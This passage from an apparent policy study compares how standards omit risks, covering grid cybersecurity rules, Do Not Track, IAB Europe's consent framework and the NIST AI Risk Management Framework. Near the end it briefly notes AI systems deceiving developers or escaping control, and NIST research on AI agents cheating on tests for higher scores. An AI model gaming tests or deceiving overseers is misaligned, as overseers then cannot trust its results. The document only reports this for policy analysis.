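NERC examined the methods that companies of various sizes had devised and concluded that they generally failed to identify all critical assets. In February 2011 it asked FERC to approve 17 fixed criteria instead. The assets these classed as critical included sites with at least 1,500 MW of generation, transmission facilities operating at 500 kilovolts or more, and plants that a grid operator's recovery plan relied on to restart the network after a blackout. FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2011), which proposed approving the criteria, reported NERC's survey estimates of their effect.

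| Critical assets identified | Companies' own methods | Fixed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Substations at 500 kV and above | 270 | 437 |
| Control centres | 425 | 553 |
| Share of substations at 300 kV and above | 50% | 70% |

The number of control centres on the lists rose by 30 per cent and the number of 500 kV substations by 62 per cent. Companies applying their own methods had left out 167 of the 437 largest substations.

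Not all 167 should be counted as errors. NV Energy, a Nevada utility, objected that the 500 kV rule would capture lines that served a single area and that the wider grid did not depend on. Hydro-Québec complained that voltage and megawatts do not show how much an asset matters. Under the criteria, fewer generators below about 300 MW counted as critical, and 201 control centres remained outside the list. The survey shows fairly clearly that self-assessment covered fewer control centres and fewer of the largest substations, but not how many of the omissions were dangerous.

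The 1,500 MW threshold was a compromise. NERC's drafters based it on the largest reserves that grid operators keep for emergencies. They estimated that it would cover about 146 generators with 29 per cent of US generating capacity, according to FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012), which approved the criteria. At these sites, companies only had to consider computer systems that were shared by several units and could affect 1,500 MW within 15 minutes. A 2,000 MW plant with four equal units and four separate control systems could be a critical asset with no critical cyber assets. This exclusion was defensible, because separating the systems makes a plant harder to attack. But the five 600 MW plants in the earlier example would still have been exempt unless they met another criterion, even though an attack on all of them would have removed 3,000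 MW, twice the threshold.

FERC also worried that attackers could use a public threshold to identify facilities with no mandatory protection. It treated the criteria as an interim step and set a deadline of March 2013 for standards that met all its 2008 orders. Companies never had to apply the 2011 criteria in that form. FERC's *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013) approved a replacement, and companies moved directly to it from their self-chosen methods in 2016. Version 5 kept fixed thresholds but used them to sort computer systems into high, medium and low impact. Systems below the upper thresholds now carried a few duties instead of none, so the owner of the 600 MW plant could no longer avoid every duty by signing an empty list.

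Difficulty of measurement does not explain the original gap very well. How critical a substation is may be hard to calculate, but its voltage is not, and the drafters could have used voltage from the start. Government also contributed to the delay. FERC could have returned the 2008 standards, but it preferred to have flawed rules in force while NERC improved them, and the improvements took eight years to reach companies. The industry's drafting process produced both the self-defined scope and the thresholds that later corrected it. In between, NERC obtained embarrassing survey figures, and FERC kept asking it for improvements.

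### Low-impact systems and network monitoring

Most of the grid's computer systems are classed as low impact, and the remaining disputes about scope are mainly about the minimum their owners must do to protect them. In March 2023 FERC approved rules on equipment vendors' remote access to these systems (Morgan Lewis, *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems*, 2023). FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved further requirements for systems that outsiders can reach over a network. Companies must verify the identity of remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. The reason was the one Assante had given in 2009, that an attack on many small facilities at once could do far more damage than an attack on any one.

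About 70 companies, associations and individuals commented on the proposal for the 2008 rule, and 28 commented on the thresholds. For this order, FERC received four comments in 2025: one from NERC, one filed jointly by six trade associations, and two from individuals, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky. The associations represent a large part of the industry, so the number of filings understates its involvement. Only the two individuals asked for stricter rules.

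Haddad objected that the standard required companies to detect an intruder but not to respond. He cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that has stayed hidden in American infrastructure networks for long periods. Ravnitzky wanted deadlines for responding and barriers to stop intruders moving from small systems to larger ones. FERC acknowledged that the standard explicitly required a response only when an incident disrupts a system, but declined to add a broader requirement. It noted that companies must already have incident response plans, and it encouraged NERC to consider deadlines in future guidance. It also dropped its idea of ordering a study of new threats after NERC and the associations said the study would duplicate work under way.

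Cost may have mattered, though FERC did not give it as a reason. The new standard applies to 1,673 US organisations, and FERC estimated that each of the 406 small ones would spend about $34,000 complying. That is a small amount for a power company, but a duty to investigate every alarm could cost much more, because someone would have to be available to do it.

Drafting can narrow a regulator's request, as a dispute over network monitoring shows. Firewalls monitor the edge of a network, and an intruder who gets past them can often move between devices unnoticed. In January 2023 FERC therefore ordered NERC to require monitoring of internal traffic for high-impact systems and for medium-impact systems with outside connections. FERC wanted this throughout the "CIP-networked environment", a term it did not define. NERC's draft covered only traffic inside the electronic perimeter around the protected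 systems. It left out the systems outside that perimeter that control physical access and logins, although an attacker who took over one of those could enter as a trusted user.

NERC argued that its reading followed the order's wording, which had given the perimeter as an example, and that it directed limited resources to the most critical networks. The reading was convenient, but it was also fair because FERC's wording was vague. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) approved the narrower standard in June 2025 and ordered NERC to extend it to the omitted systems. NERC's *Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* gives September 2026 as the deadline for submitting the extension. The narrower duties start about three years after approval, and many companies have two more years, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes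 New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*. On that schedule, some companies will begin monitoring around 2030, seven years after FERC first ordered it. The requirements do not cover low-impact systems.

### What utilities knew about their equipment

FERC would probably have written worse rules without the utilities, whose comments on the 2008 rule explained why ordinary office security can be dangerous in a power plant. An office can install a patch overnight and restart any computer that fails, but a plant's controllers may run continuously for years, and a poorly tested patch can stop them. Associations of public power companies pointed out that installing the patch is therefore sometimes riskier than leaving the flaw in place. Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, reported that antivirus software conflicted with some older control systems. NERC added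 that manufacturers had built much of the installed equipment without easy access to updates, and that this equipment still had years of useful life.

Utilities also knew that if every company had to replace old equipment by the same deadline, suppliers could not keep up, customers would pay more, and the new devices might soon be obsolete because security technology was changing quickly. Manitoba Hydro warned that strict limits on exceptions would make little difference to control centres but would force early replacement at remote sites.

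FERC accepted much of this. It had proposed a narrow exception for requirements that were not technically feasible, and after reading the comments it agreed that "feasible" should also mean safe and operationally reasonable. A company that used the exception would have to document it, report it and get it approved. FERC refused to extend the exception to new equipment because the argument for it was based on old equipment.

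FERC was much less receptive to two other phrases in the industry's draft. Companies were to apply the standards using "reasonable business judgment", which NERC's own explanatory document linked to a doctrine in company law under which courts rarely second-guess managers. They could also skip certain requirements by recording their "acceptance of risk". FERC ordered NERC to remove both phrases, because the grid is interconnected and a company that accepts a risk may also expose its neighbours to it. NERC agreed, although several utilities argued that the phrases provided necessary flexibility.

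The utilities therefore knew most about how to protect a particular machine. Deciding which machines needed protection required knowledge of the whole network, which many of them lacked. AMP-Ohio, which advocated for small generators, acknowledged this and asked that regional bodies identify the critical assets instead. FERC refused, partly because it thought this would overburden those bodies.

The argument about exceptions returned when NERC updated the standards for software-based "virtual" machines. Its draft qualified several requirements with the words "per system capability", which FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) described as a self-implementing exception. FERC approved the 11 revised standards in March 2026 but directed NERC to oversee the alternative measures companies adopt and to keep them consistent.

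## Online tracking: Do Not Track and the advertising industry's consent standard

Advertisers, browser makers and privacy campaigners began negotiating a standard for online tracking in 2011. Nobody could send a weak standard back to them, as FERC could with the utilities. They produced Do Not Track, a signal that all the major browsers could send but few websites obeyed. In Europe the advertising industry later wrote its own standard, the Transparency and Consent Framework, to record whether people had agreed to tracking. Websites adopted it widely, but a Belgian regulator and court found that it fell short of EU privacy law.

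Both standards deal with companies tracking people across websites. Most web pages load material from companies other than the site's owner. When a news site displays an advert, the reader's browser contacts an advertising company, which can store a cookie (a small file containing a unique number) on the reader's computer. The company sees the same number whenever that browser loads another page with its adverts. Within weeks it may hold a long list of what one person has read about illnesses, debts or politics. In these standards, the site a user chose to visit is the first party, and the companies it brings in are third parties.

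### How Do Not Track worked

In 2007 ten American consumer groups called for a Do Not Track list, modelled on the national list of people who do not want calls from telemarketers. Browser makers turned the idea into a signal. If a user switches it on, the browser adds the line "DNT: 1" to each request it sends. A zero means the user allows tracking, and no line means the user has expressed no preference.

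The signal is a request to the website and the advertising companies. It does not block tracking, so they decide how to respond. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), the final version of the specification, allowed a server to reply with a status code. N meant that it was not tracking the user, C that it had the user's consent, and D that it was disregarding the signal.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's technical standards, set up a working group in 2011. The group worked on two documents, one defining the Do Not Track signal and the other defining what a company had to do on receiving it. It grew to around 100 people, according to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group whose John Simpson took part. W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group* page lists former participants from Microsoft, Adobe, Comcast, eBay, Nielsen and the Network Advertising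 Initiative, a trade body, alongside academics and campaigners. Companies with a financial interest had to join W3C and pay dues, but public-interest participants could apply to be invited experts. The group's charter set the expected commitment at one working day a week for each participant and two for editors. That is a lot of time for a small charity, but campaigners had better access to this group than they have to most ISO committees.

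### "Do not target" or "do not collect"

In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of American advertising associations, promised at a White House event to start work on honouring browser signals, which it expected to finish within nine months. The alliance's existing opt-out programme let people stop companies from showing them targeted adverts, but not from collecting data about them. A month later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said that an effective system should also stop most of this collection. Campaigners agreed, and the dispute became known as "do not target" against "do not collect".

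Advertising companies used their knowledge of the business to explain why they needed to collect some data even when users objected. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), which accompanied the chairs' ruling on the dispute, records their reasons for keeping detailed lists of the pages people visited. Fraud investigators might need the lists for years, and advertisers wanted proof, typically for a year, that a campaign had run as agreed. Chris Mejia of the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB) said that American accounting law required companies to keep some records for up to seven years.

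The group checked some of these claims, which standards committees do not always do. It invited the president of the body behind the one-year rule, who said the body had waived the rule for companies that asked on privacy grounds. Two accountants from Deloitte explained what auditors require. The group still could not agree on how long companies should keep the records. Campaigners also disliked the industry's plan to keep the records in the same database as its marketing data, separated only by access controls.

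In June 2012 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla and researchers at Stanford proposed a technical alternative to tracking individuals: sorting users into groups of at least 1,024 people with similar interests. An advertiser could then reach likely car buyers without being able to recognise any one of them. Industry representatives were open to targeting groups but refused to give up cookies with unique numbers.

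By July 2013 the group had two competing texts. Peter Swire, a law professor who co-chaired the group with Matthias Schunter of Intel, had worked with W3C staff on a "June draft", and the DAA had submitted the other. Both texts made exceptions for "permitted uses" such as security, but they defined tracking differently.

| | June draft | DAA proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "tracking" | Keeping or using, after the page has loaded, any record that could be linked to a user, browser or device | Collecting and keeping, or using, the addresses of pages visited across unrelated sites, linked to a user, computer or device |
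| Interest scores attached to a cookie | Banned outside the permitted uses | Allowed once the company deletes the addresses |
| Targeted adverts for people who send the signal | Banned | Allowed |
| Unique numbers in cookies | Only if a permitted use requires them and there is no reasonable alternative | No specific limit |

Shane Wiley of Yahoo explained the second row with an example. The user with cookie 1234 might have a score of 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for buying flowers. Under the DAA's text, a company could calculate those scores from the user's browsing, delete the page addresses, and keep using the scores to choose adverts, and none of this would count as tracking. Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, objected that a company could even store a precise description of every page somebody read, as long as nobody could work out the address.

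The proposal would have tightened the DAA's own rules on market research data. But Aleecia McDonald, Swire's predecessor as co-chair, pointed out that in other ways it was weaker than the alliance's existing opt-out, which at least stopped targeted adverts. Mike Zaneis, the IAB's general counsel, said the industry had once been willing to treat the signal as an opt-out, but that this was "no longer tenable" because 20 to 25 per cent of users were now sending it and he expected the figure to approach half. The industry had been willing to offer the DAA's own opt-out while hardly anyone used it. By April 2013 fewer than two million people had done so, under 1 per cent of the US population.

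This is stronger evidence of commercial interest than anything in the power-grid case, because an industry representative linked the change of position to the number of people opting out. But industry was divided over the stricter text. The browser makers Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla preferred the June draft, as did the Online Publishers Association, even though its members sell advertising. The association objected that people who had switched on Do Not Track would not expect to keep seeing adverts based on their browsing.

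On 15 July 2013 the chairs chose the June draft as the basis for further work. The DAA left two months later. Its managing director, Mastria (2013), wrote that after more than two years the alliance no longer believed the group could produce a workable solution. The alliance planned to continue in its own forum, much as the banks had taken their request from the IETF to ETSI. Some of the associations on the alliance's board stayed in the W3C group, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*.

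Swire had also left by then and doubted that any text could satisfy both sides, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*. In a poll of the group later that year, 20 participants voted to disband and 22 voted against. Consumer Watchdog found that advertisers and privacy advocates both voted to disband. Their reasons presumably differed, since advertisers could accept having no standard and privacy advocates feared a weak one.

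### How good the advertisers' objections were

Advertisers could reasonably object that a signal sent by default did not express a user's preference. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal unless the user turned it off, although the group had agreed that browsers should not do this. Antivirus programs and routers could also add the signal, and Wiley warned that more than 80 per cent of users might end up sending it. Alex Fowler of Mozilla asked for evidence of signals on that scale, and the chairs concluded that the extent of the problem was unclear.

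But the DAA's text was no better than the June draft at filtering out accidental signals, and it allowed companies to keep targeting people who had deliberately switched the signal on. Microsoft stopped turning the signal on by default in 2015, and the final specification requires browsers to leave it off until the user makes a choice. Websites still did not adopt the specification, so the default cannot have been the only obstacle.

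The group accommodated many of the complaints about workability. W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), the final version of the second document, lets third parties collect data for billing and audits, security, debugging, and limiting how often a person sees the same advert. They may not use that data for other purposes and must publish how long they keep it.

The argument about free content is harder to judge. David Wainberg of AppNexus, an advertising technology company, warned that the June draft would reduce the diversity of publishers online. The chairs replied that the business was very new. The Network Advertising Initiative had grown from fewer than five members in 2004 to almost 100. This suggests that the web can survive without behavioural advertising, but it does not show that a small site that had come to rely on it would survive losing it. The final text does not restrict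 contextual adverts, such as one for tents beside an article on camping. The effect on publishers therefore depended on how much more they earned with tracking than without it, and the group never agreed on how much that was.

Smaller advertising companies also complained that the rules favoured the largest platforms. An opinion piece in the trade publication AdExchanger argued that Do Not Track would restrict independent firms while Google, Facebook and Amazon kept collecting data. The final text partly addresses this, because a company whose button appears on somebody else's page counts as a third party until the user clicks it. But first parties may collect and use whatever they learn from their own visitors. The text defines tracking as collecting data on a person's activity across different "contexts", or using that data outside the context it came from, and it treats everything one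 company controls as a single context. A company with a search engine, a video site and a map service could therefore combine a person's activity on all of them into one profile, provided that users could easily discover the common ownership.

Do Not Track was also easy to refuse. A company that ignored the signal was supposed to send the D code and give its reasons in its privacy policy, but a company that did neither had never agreed to follow the specification. Xueyuan (2019) announced the group's closure on 17 January 2019, and the W3C published both documents as notes, a status that carries no endorsement from its members. The W3C cited too little adoption and no sign that more would follow.

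### The same idea with a law behind it

In 2020 the privacy researchers Ashkan Soltani and Sebastian Zimmeck proposed a similar signal, Global Privacy Control (GPC). *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025) lists their collaborators, including Mozilla, the EFF, the New York Times and the Washington Post. The collaborators also included the Online Publishers Association, by then renamed Digital Content Next, but not the big advertising associations.

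GPC is technically hardly more sophisticated than Do Not Track. Its main advantage is that its designers did not have to persuade advertisers to accept a definition. California law already gave people a right to stop businesses from selling their personal information or sharing it for advertising, and state regulations treat the signal as a way to exercise that right. McDonald foresaw such a possibility in a 2016 email, quoted in *What Rules the Internet?*, a study of privacy debates at the W3C. In the worst case, McDonald wrote, "the law itself will serve as the compliance spec".

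In 2022, California's attorney general announced the first public settlement over GPC, in which the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million, partly for ignoring the signal. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web-tracking research, credits this settlement with establishing that ignoring GPC breaks the state's privacy law, though a settlement is not a court ruling. In 2025 the state's privacy agency, now called CalPrivacy, fined the farm-supplies chain Tractor Supply $1.35 million for violations that included failing to honour such signals. Attorneys general in Colorado and Connecticut have also brought cases, according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), which says compliance is improving slowly.

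Compliance with the Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal is still far from complete. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) reports a March 2026 audit of 7,634 websites in which Google ignored the signal in 86 per cent of cases. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at 'industrial scale,' survey finds* (2026) also names Facebook and Microsoft. Outsiders can run such audits because they can send the signal and watch which tracking cookies arrive, but they cannot see what a company later does with data it already holds.

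In October 2025 California enacted a law that extends the duty to browser makers. From 1 January 2027 every browser must offer an opt-out signal in a setting that is easy for "a reasonable person to locate and configure", as quoted in Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025). The law does not require browsers to switch the setting on, which avoids the old dispute about defaults. Browser makers that comply are not liable if a website ignores the signal, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 4 December 2026 CalPrivacy (2026) opened a public consultation on detailed rules for the signals.

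GPC has legal backing, but it covers less than Do Not Track did. People use it to tell a business not to sell or share their personal data, or use it for advertising based on their activity elsewhere. The business can still collect the data and use it on its own site, so large platforms keep much of the advantage they had under Do Not Track. More than half of the 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws require or recommend honouring such signals. However, *What to expect when you're expecting the Global Privacy Control* (Gilbert, 2026) finds that companies are still unsure how far an opt-out extends.

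### From the consent banner to the consent string

In Europe, by contrast, a website generally needs a visitor's consent before it stores advertising cookies, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, sets strict conditions for consent. A page may involve hundreds of advertising companies, and each needs to know what the visitor decided. IAB Europe, the industry's European association, created the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) to communicate that decision. *What Rules the Internet?* contrasts the TCF with Do Not Track because the TCF's participants came from a single type of stakeholder.

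Suppose a woman in Brussels opens a recipe site for the first time. The site shows her a consent banner, using software from a company called a consent management platform. The banner lists the companies that want to process her data and their purposes, such as measuring how well adverts perform or building a profile to personalise them. IAB Europe sets the standard purposes and gives each participating company a number. She accepts measurement and refuses personalised adverts.

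The software turns these choices into a row of ones and zeros, with a position for each purpose and each company. A one in the position for measurement means yes, and a zero in the position for personalised adverts means no. The software then compresses the row into a short run of characters, called the TC String, and stores a cookie on the visitor's device. SCL's *Belgian Market Court confirms limited role of IAB Europe in the TCF* (2025) explains that the string and the cookie can be linked to the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

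While the recipes load, the site offers its advertising space for sale. Many sites do this through OpenRTB, a protocol for automated auctions. A request goes to potential bidders with details of the page and the device, the TC String, and usually an identifier for the visitor. Each company is supposed to check the string for its number and the purposes for which it wants to use the data, and then use the data only as the visitor allowed. The winner's advert appears a fraction of a second later.

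The industry has a good argument for a common format, because without one a visitor's refusal might never reach companies far down the chain. But the consent string only records the visitor's decision, not whether the visitor understood the banner, and it cannot stop a bidder from copying the data.

The consent string sometimes records the visitor's decision incorrectly. In 2020, Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos examined 1,426 European websites with TCF banners. They found 141 that recorded consent before the visitor had made a choice and 27 that recorded consent after the visitor had refused. An advertising company that received one of these strings would have had a correctly formatted record of consent the visitor had not given.

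### The Belgian case

Complaints about the TCF reached regulators in 2019. IAB Europe essentially argued that it had written a standard and did not handle anybody's data. The Belgian Data Protection Authority rejected this argument on 2 February 2022, deciding that the TC String was personal data and that IAB Europe shared legal responsibility for it as a "joint controller". It also found that the banners described the processing too vaguely for people to understand what they were agreeing to. It fined IAB Europe €250,000 and ordered it to produce a plan to correct the framework.

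IAB Europe appealed, and the Brussels court referred questions to the EU Court of Justice. In March 2024 that court held that a TC String is personal data if it can be linked to an identifier such as an IP address. It also held that an association that influences how and why its members record people's choices can be a joint controller even if it never sees the data, but that this does not automatically make it responsible for what advertisers do afterwards. The ruling is relevant to other standards bodies, although most have less control over participants than IAB Europe, which sets binding rules and can suspend those that break them.

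On 14 May 2025, the Brussels court annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds but endorsed most of the regulator's reasoning and confirmed the fine, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025). The court disagreed with the regulator on one important point, ruling that IAB Europe is not a joint controller for processing that takes place entirely within OpenRTB, where the auctions happen.

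Both sides claimed victory. IAB Europe (2025) welcomed a ruling that confirmed its "limited role", while Amnesty International's *Brussels court ruling on tracking-based ads a major win* (2025) treated it as a judgment against the consent model behind most online advertising. Amnesty's reading is too broad, because the case concerned version 2.0 of the framework, which IAB Europe had replaced in 2023, and the court did not directly address the duties of other advertising companies, as Hogan Lovells' *EU digital advertising* points out. IAB Europe's reading plays down the failure of its main defence. The judgment makes the association responsible for the record of consent, but campaigners would still have to challenge the practice that worried them most, the circulation of personal data among bidders, company by company.

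The ruling prompted some interest in replacements. A German professor proposed an alternative to the TCF that summer, according to LexisNexis' *EU advertising consent after Brussels Market Court* (2025). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to make websites respect choices that people set once in their browser, which would bring Europe closer to the Californian model. The Commission would ask the European standards bodies to write the format. The proposal exempts media companies because the Commission wants to protect their advertising income, so the argument about free content has had more success with European legislators than at the W3C.

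## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The advertising industry wrote its own consent standard, but the best-known American framework for AI came from a government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. It is therefore a way to check whether risks are left out even when companies do not do the drafting. Congress told NIST in 2020 to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. NIST meant it to suit organisations of any size in any sector, so the text is very general.

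### Four functions and one risk

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A trustworthy system is reliable and does what it is meant to do. It is safe, protects privacy, and can resist attacks and recover from them. Its makers are open about it and accountable for it. People can understand how it works and what its outputs mean, and it treats people fairly, which includes controlling harmful bias. These characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy may make a model less accurate, particularly for groups with little data.

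The practical part of the framework has four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture. Map covers identifying what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers the decisions that follow. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Most subcategories are a single sentence describing something the organisation should have in place.

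An employer that wants software to rank job applications could use the framework to address the risk that the software favours men because it learned from past hiring. Under Govern, the employer makes an executive responsible and decides how much risk it will tolerate. Under Map, its staff record how they will use the rankings and note that the training data may reflect old prejudices. The employer can abandon the project at this point. Under Measure, an analyst submits pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and finds that the software shortlists 30 per cent of the men and 21 per cent of the women. Under Manage, the employer can have the software corrected, restrict its use, reject it, or accept the remaining risk and document it.

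NIST does not say whether a gap of nine percentage points is acceptable, because it leaves risk tolerance to each organisation. Employment law may determine whether it is, but an employer could complete every step of the framework and still use the software. The risk would fall partly on others, mainly the applicants, as with the utilities' "acceptance of risk", which FERC disallowed.

The employer might also worry that good candidates will not apply if they know software will read their applications. This is much harder to test, because the employer has no record of people who never applied. NIST instructs organizations to ensure that risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured" are "properly documented". It also warns that being unable to measure a risk does not mean that a system "necessarily poses either a high or low risk". Under this guidance, the employer would still list a risk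 that is hard to measure, though the risk may get little attention without a number.

NIST gives several reasons why AI risks are hard to measure. There is little agreement on methods, laboratory results may not hold in ordinary use, and the company that builds a system may measure risk differently from the company that uses it. Practitioners would have known the last two problems from experience.

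NIST does not audit companies or certify that they follow the framework, so a company that claims to follow it usually has only its own records as evidence. A company that wants a certificate needs a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001.

### How NIST drafted it

NIST began developing the framework with a request for information in 2021. It then held three workshops and many smaller meetings, and took public comments on a concept paper and two full drafts. Nobody voted on the text, and NIST's staff decided what to change, so a company could not block a passage as it might in a committee that needs consensus. NIST also published the comments it received, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page links to them. Outsiders can therefore see what each organisation asked for, which they cannot do for ETSI's work on encryption.

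When NIST released the framework, it said it had received about 400 sets of comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations, including technology companies, trade associations, universities and advocacy groups. Trade associations generally wanted a flexible framework that set no thresholds and distinguished the duties of developers from those of their customers. Civil-society groups generally wanted more about civil rights and the people a system affects, and a clearer statement that some systems should not be used at all. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity asked for guidance on catastrophic risks, including unlikely ones.

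Two passages changed considerably between the first draft of March 2022 and the final text. One was the classification of the qualities of trustworthy AI, which the first draft sorted into three groups. It listed accuracy and reliability among the "technical characteristics", which developers could test by standard methods, privacy, safety and the management of bias as "socio-technical", and fairness, accountability and transparency only as "guiding principles". The final version dropped the groups and put fairness and accountability in the same list as reliability. As a result, fairness became something an organisation should evaluate under the framework's Measure function.

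The other passage gives examples of harm, which the first draft divided into harms to people, organisations and systems such as the financial system. In the final version, NIST changed the last group to harm to an "ecosystem" and added damage to natural resources, the environment and the planet. NIST also tells organisations in the final text to safely stop developing or deploying a system if "catastrophic risks are present", which is at least in the spirit of what the Berkeley researchers wanted.

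With these changes, NIST gave more weight to harms that are hard to measure and that companies might have preferred to avoid, which does not fit a simple story of industry capture. But the changes put little burden on companies, and a firm has no strong reason to fight over a risk category if it can decide for itself how much of the risk to accept. The trade associations got the flexibility they wanted, but this is weak evidence of their influence because Congress had already specified that the framework would be voluntary.

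### The twelve risks of generative AI

NIST published a companion document, the Generative AI Profile, on 26 July 2024. It applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content, and lists 12 risks.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents confidently |
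| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, or correct guesses about people |
| Environmental impacts | Energy and other resources used in training and operation |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, and outputs that become too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Excessive trust in a system or emotional attachment to it |
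| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation on a large scale |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works or exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Including sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults |
| Value chain and component integration | Flaws in data, models or software from other suppliers |

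President Biden had ordered the profile in October 2023. NIST drew on a public working group with more than 2,500 members, which focused on governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents. NIST then took comments on a draft. It listed only risks that were new with generative AI or made worse by it, and that already had some empirical evidence behind them. It deliberately left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

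The profile's main omission is a category for AI systems that deceive their developers or escape their control, and the evidence requirement probably explains this better than lobbying does. In mid-2024 there was little evidence of such behaviour, and much of it came from artificial experiments. The requirement is reasonable, but it makes a list go out of date quickly. By March 2026 NIST had published its own research on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) cheating on tests to get higher scores, as it reported in a briefing to its advisory committee (NIST, 2026). That problem does not fit neatly into any of the 12 categories.

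The April 2024 draft suggested more than 400 actions for dealing with the risks, and the final profile has just over 200. The cut alone is weak evidence of industry influence, because other readers might also prefer a shorter list.

### The line-by-line audit

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), the most detailed attempt to count what the NIST framework misses, finds that it leaves 69.23 per cent of identified risks unaddressed. The study also covers ALTAI, a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI from the European Commission's expert group, and a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office.

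Five researchers read each of the three documents line by line between May 2023 and May 2024. They recorded a "security concern" wherever following the text could weaken security, for example by exposing sensitive data. They found 136 concerns, 78 of them in NIST's text. Their agreement on the NIST text was high, at 0.88 out of a possible 1. They rated each concern's likelihood from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection, mostly the more serious ones, and the researchers kept a reviewed concern if at least three experts accepted it.

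The 69.23 per cent figure is the share of concerns that the researchers rated high or extremely high. Every concern they counted was a fault in the text, and they did not count the security risks that NIST handles well. If NIST fixed all the minor faults and none of the serious ones, the figure would rise to 100 per cent. It therefore shows how serious the researchers thought the faults were, not the share of AI security risks that the framework covers.

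The paper is also inconsistent about the number. The abstract's figure corresponds to 54 of the 78 concerns, the discussion section gives 44 (56.41 per cent), and the section on NIST lists 19 extremely high and 30 high, which total 49 (62.8 per cent). One table swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI. The results also call the NIST document the Playbook, which is a companion with suggested actions, so it is not entirely clear which text the researchers scored. They acknowledge that their ratings were subjective, that four experts is a small panel, and that none of the three documents was designed mainly as a security standard.

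The individual findings are more useful than the percentage. The researchers attributed 32 of the NIST concerns to processes without enough detail and 20 to ambiguous wording. They objected, for example, that NIST refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and does not specify when a supplier's component exceeds an organisation's risk tolerance. Those gaps follow from NIST's decision to let organisations set their own limits. The power grid survey was better evidence of the drawbacks of such a decision, because it compared the utilities' own lists with fixed criteria. The audit includes no such comparison and does not show how companies that use NIST's framework behave.

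### What the White House told NIST to delete

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, instructed NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to NIST's website. The plan listed this instruction under a heading about protecting free speech and American values. It did not argue that the risks were impossible to measure or that companies had found them expensive to address.

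This is unusually clear evidence that governments also remove risks from standards, because an elected government named the subjects and published the instruction. Outsiders usually have to guess why a standard omits a risk, with only meeting minutes or no record to go on. Some companies may have been pleased by the deletions, but the government's instruction would be enough to explain them.

It is less clear how much NIST would delete. The 2023 framework has a category on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risks, which NIST would presumably have to remove. Misinformation is more prominent in the Generative AI Profile, under information integrity, than in the framework, but the plan named only the framework. NIST could delete the phrase "climate change" and still ask companies to assess how much energy their models use. The plan did not list harmful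 bias for deletion, although the administration's hostility to diversity programmes makes it an obvious candidate for rewriting.

NIST has been slow to carry out the instruction. In March 2026 it still listed a revised framework among its future work, and in August its website carried a notice that a new version was in progress. The 2023 text therefore remains current more than a year after the plan. NIST has continued to add to that text, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure that would point operators towards specific risk management practices.

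### The Center and the consortium

The administration also changed how companies work with NIST. The Biden administration had set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department made the Center industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing commercial AI and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

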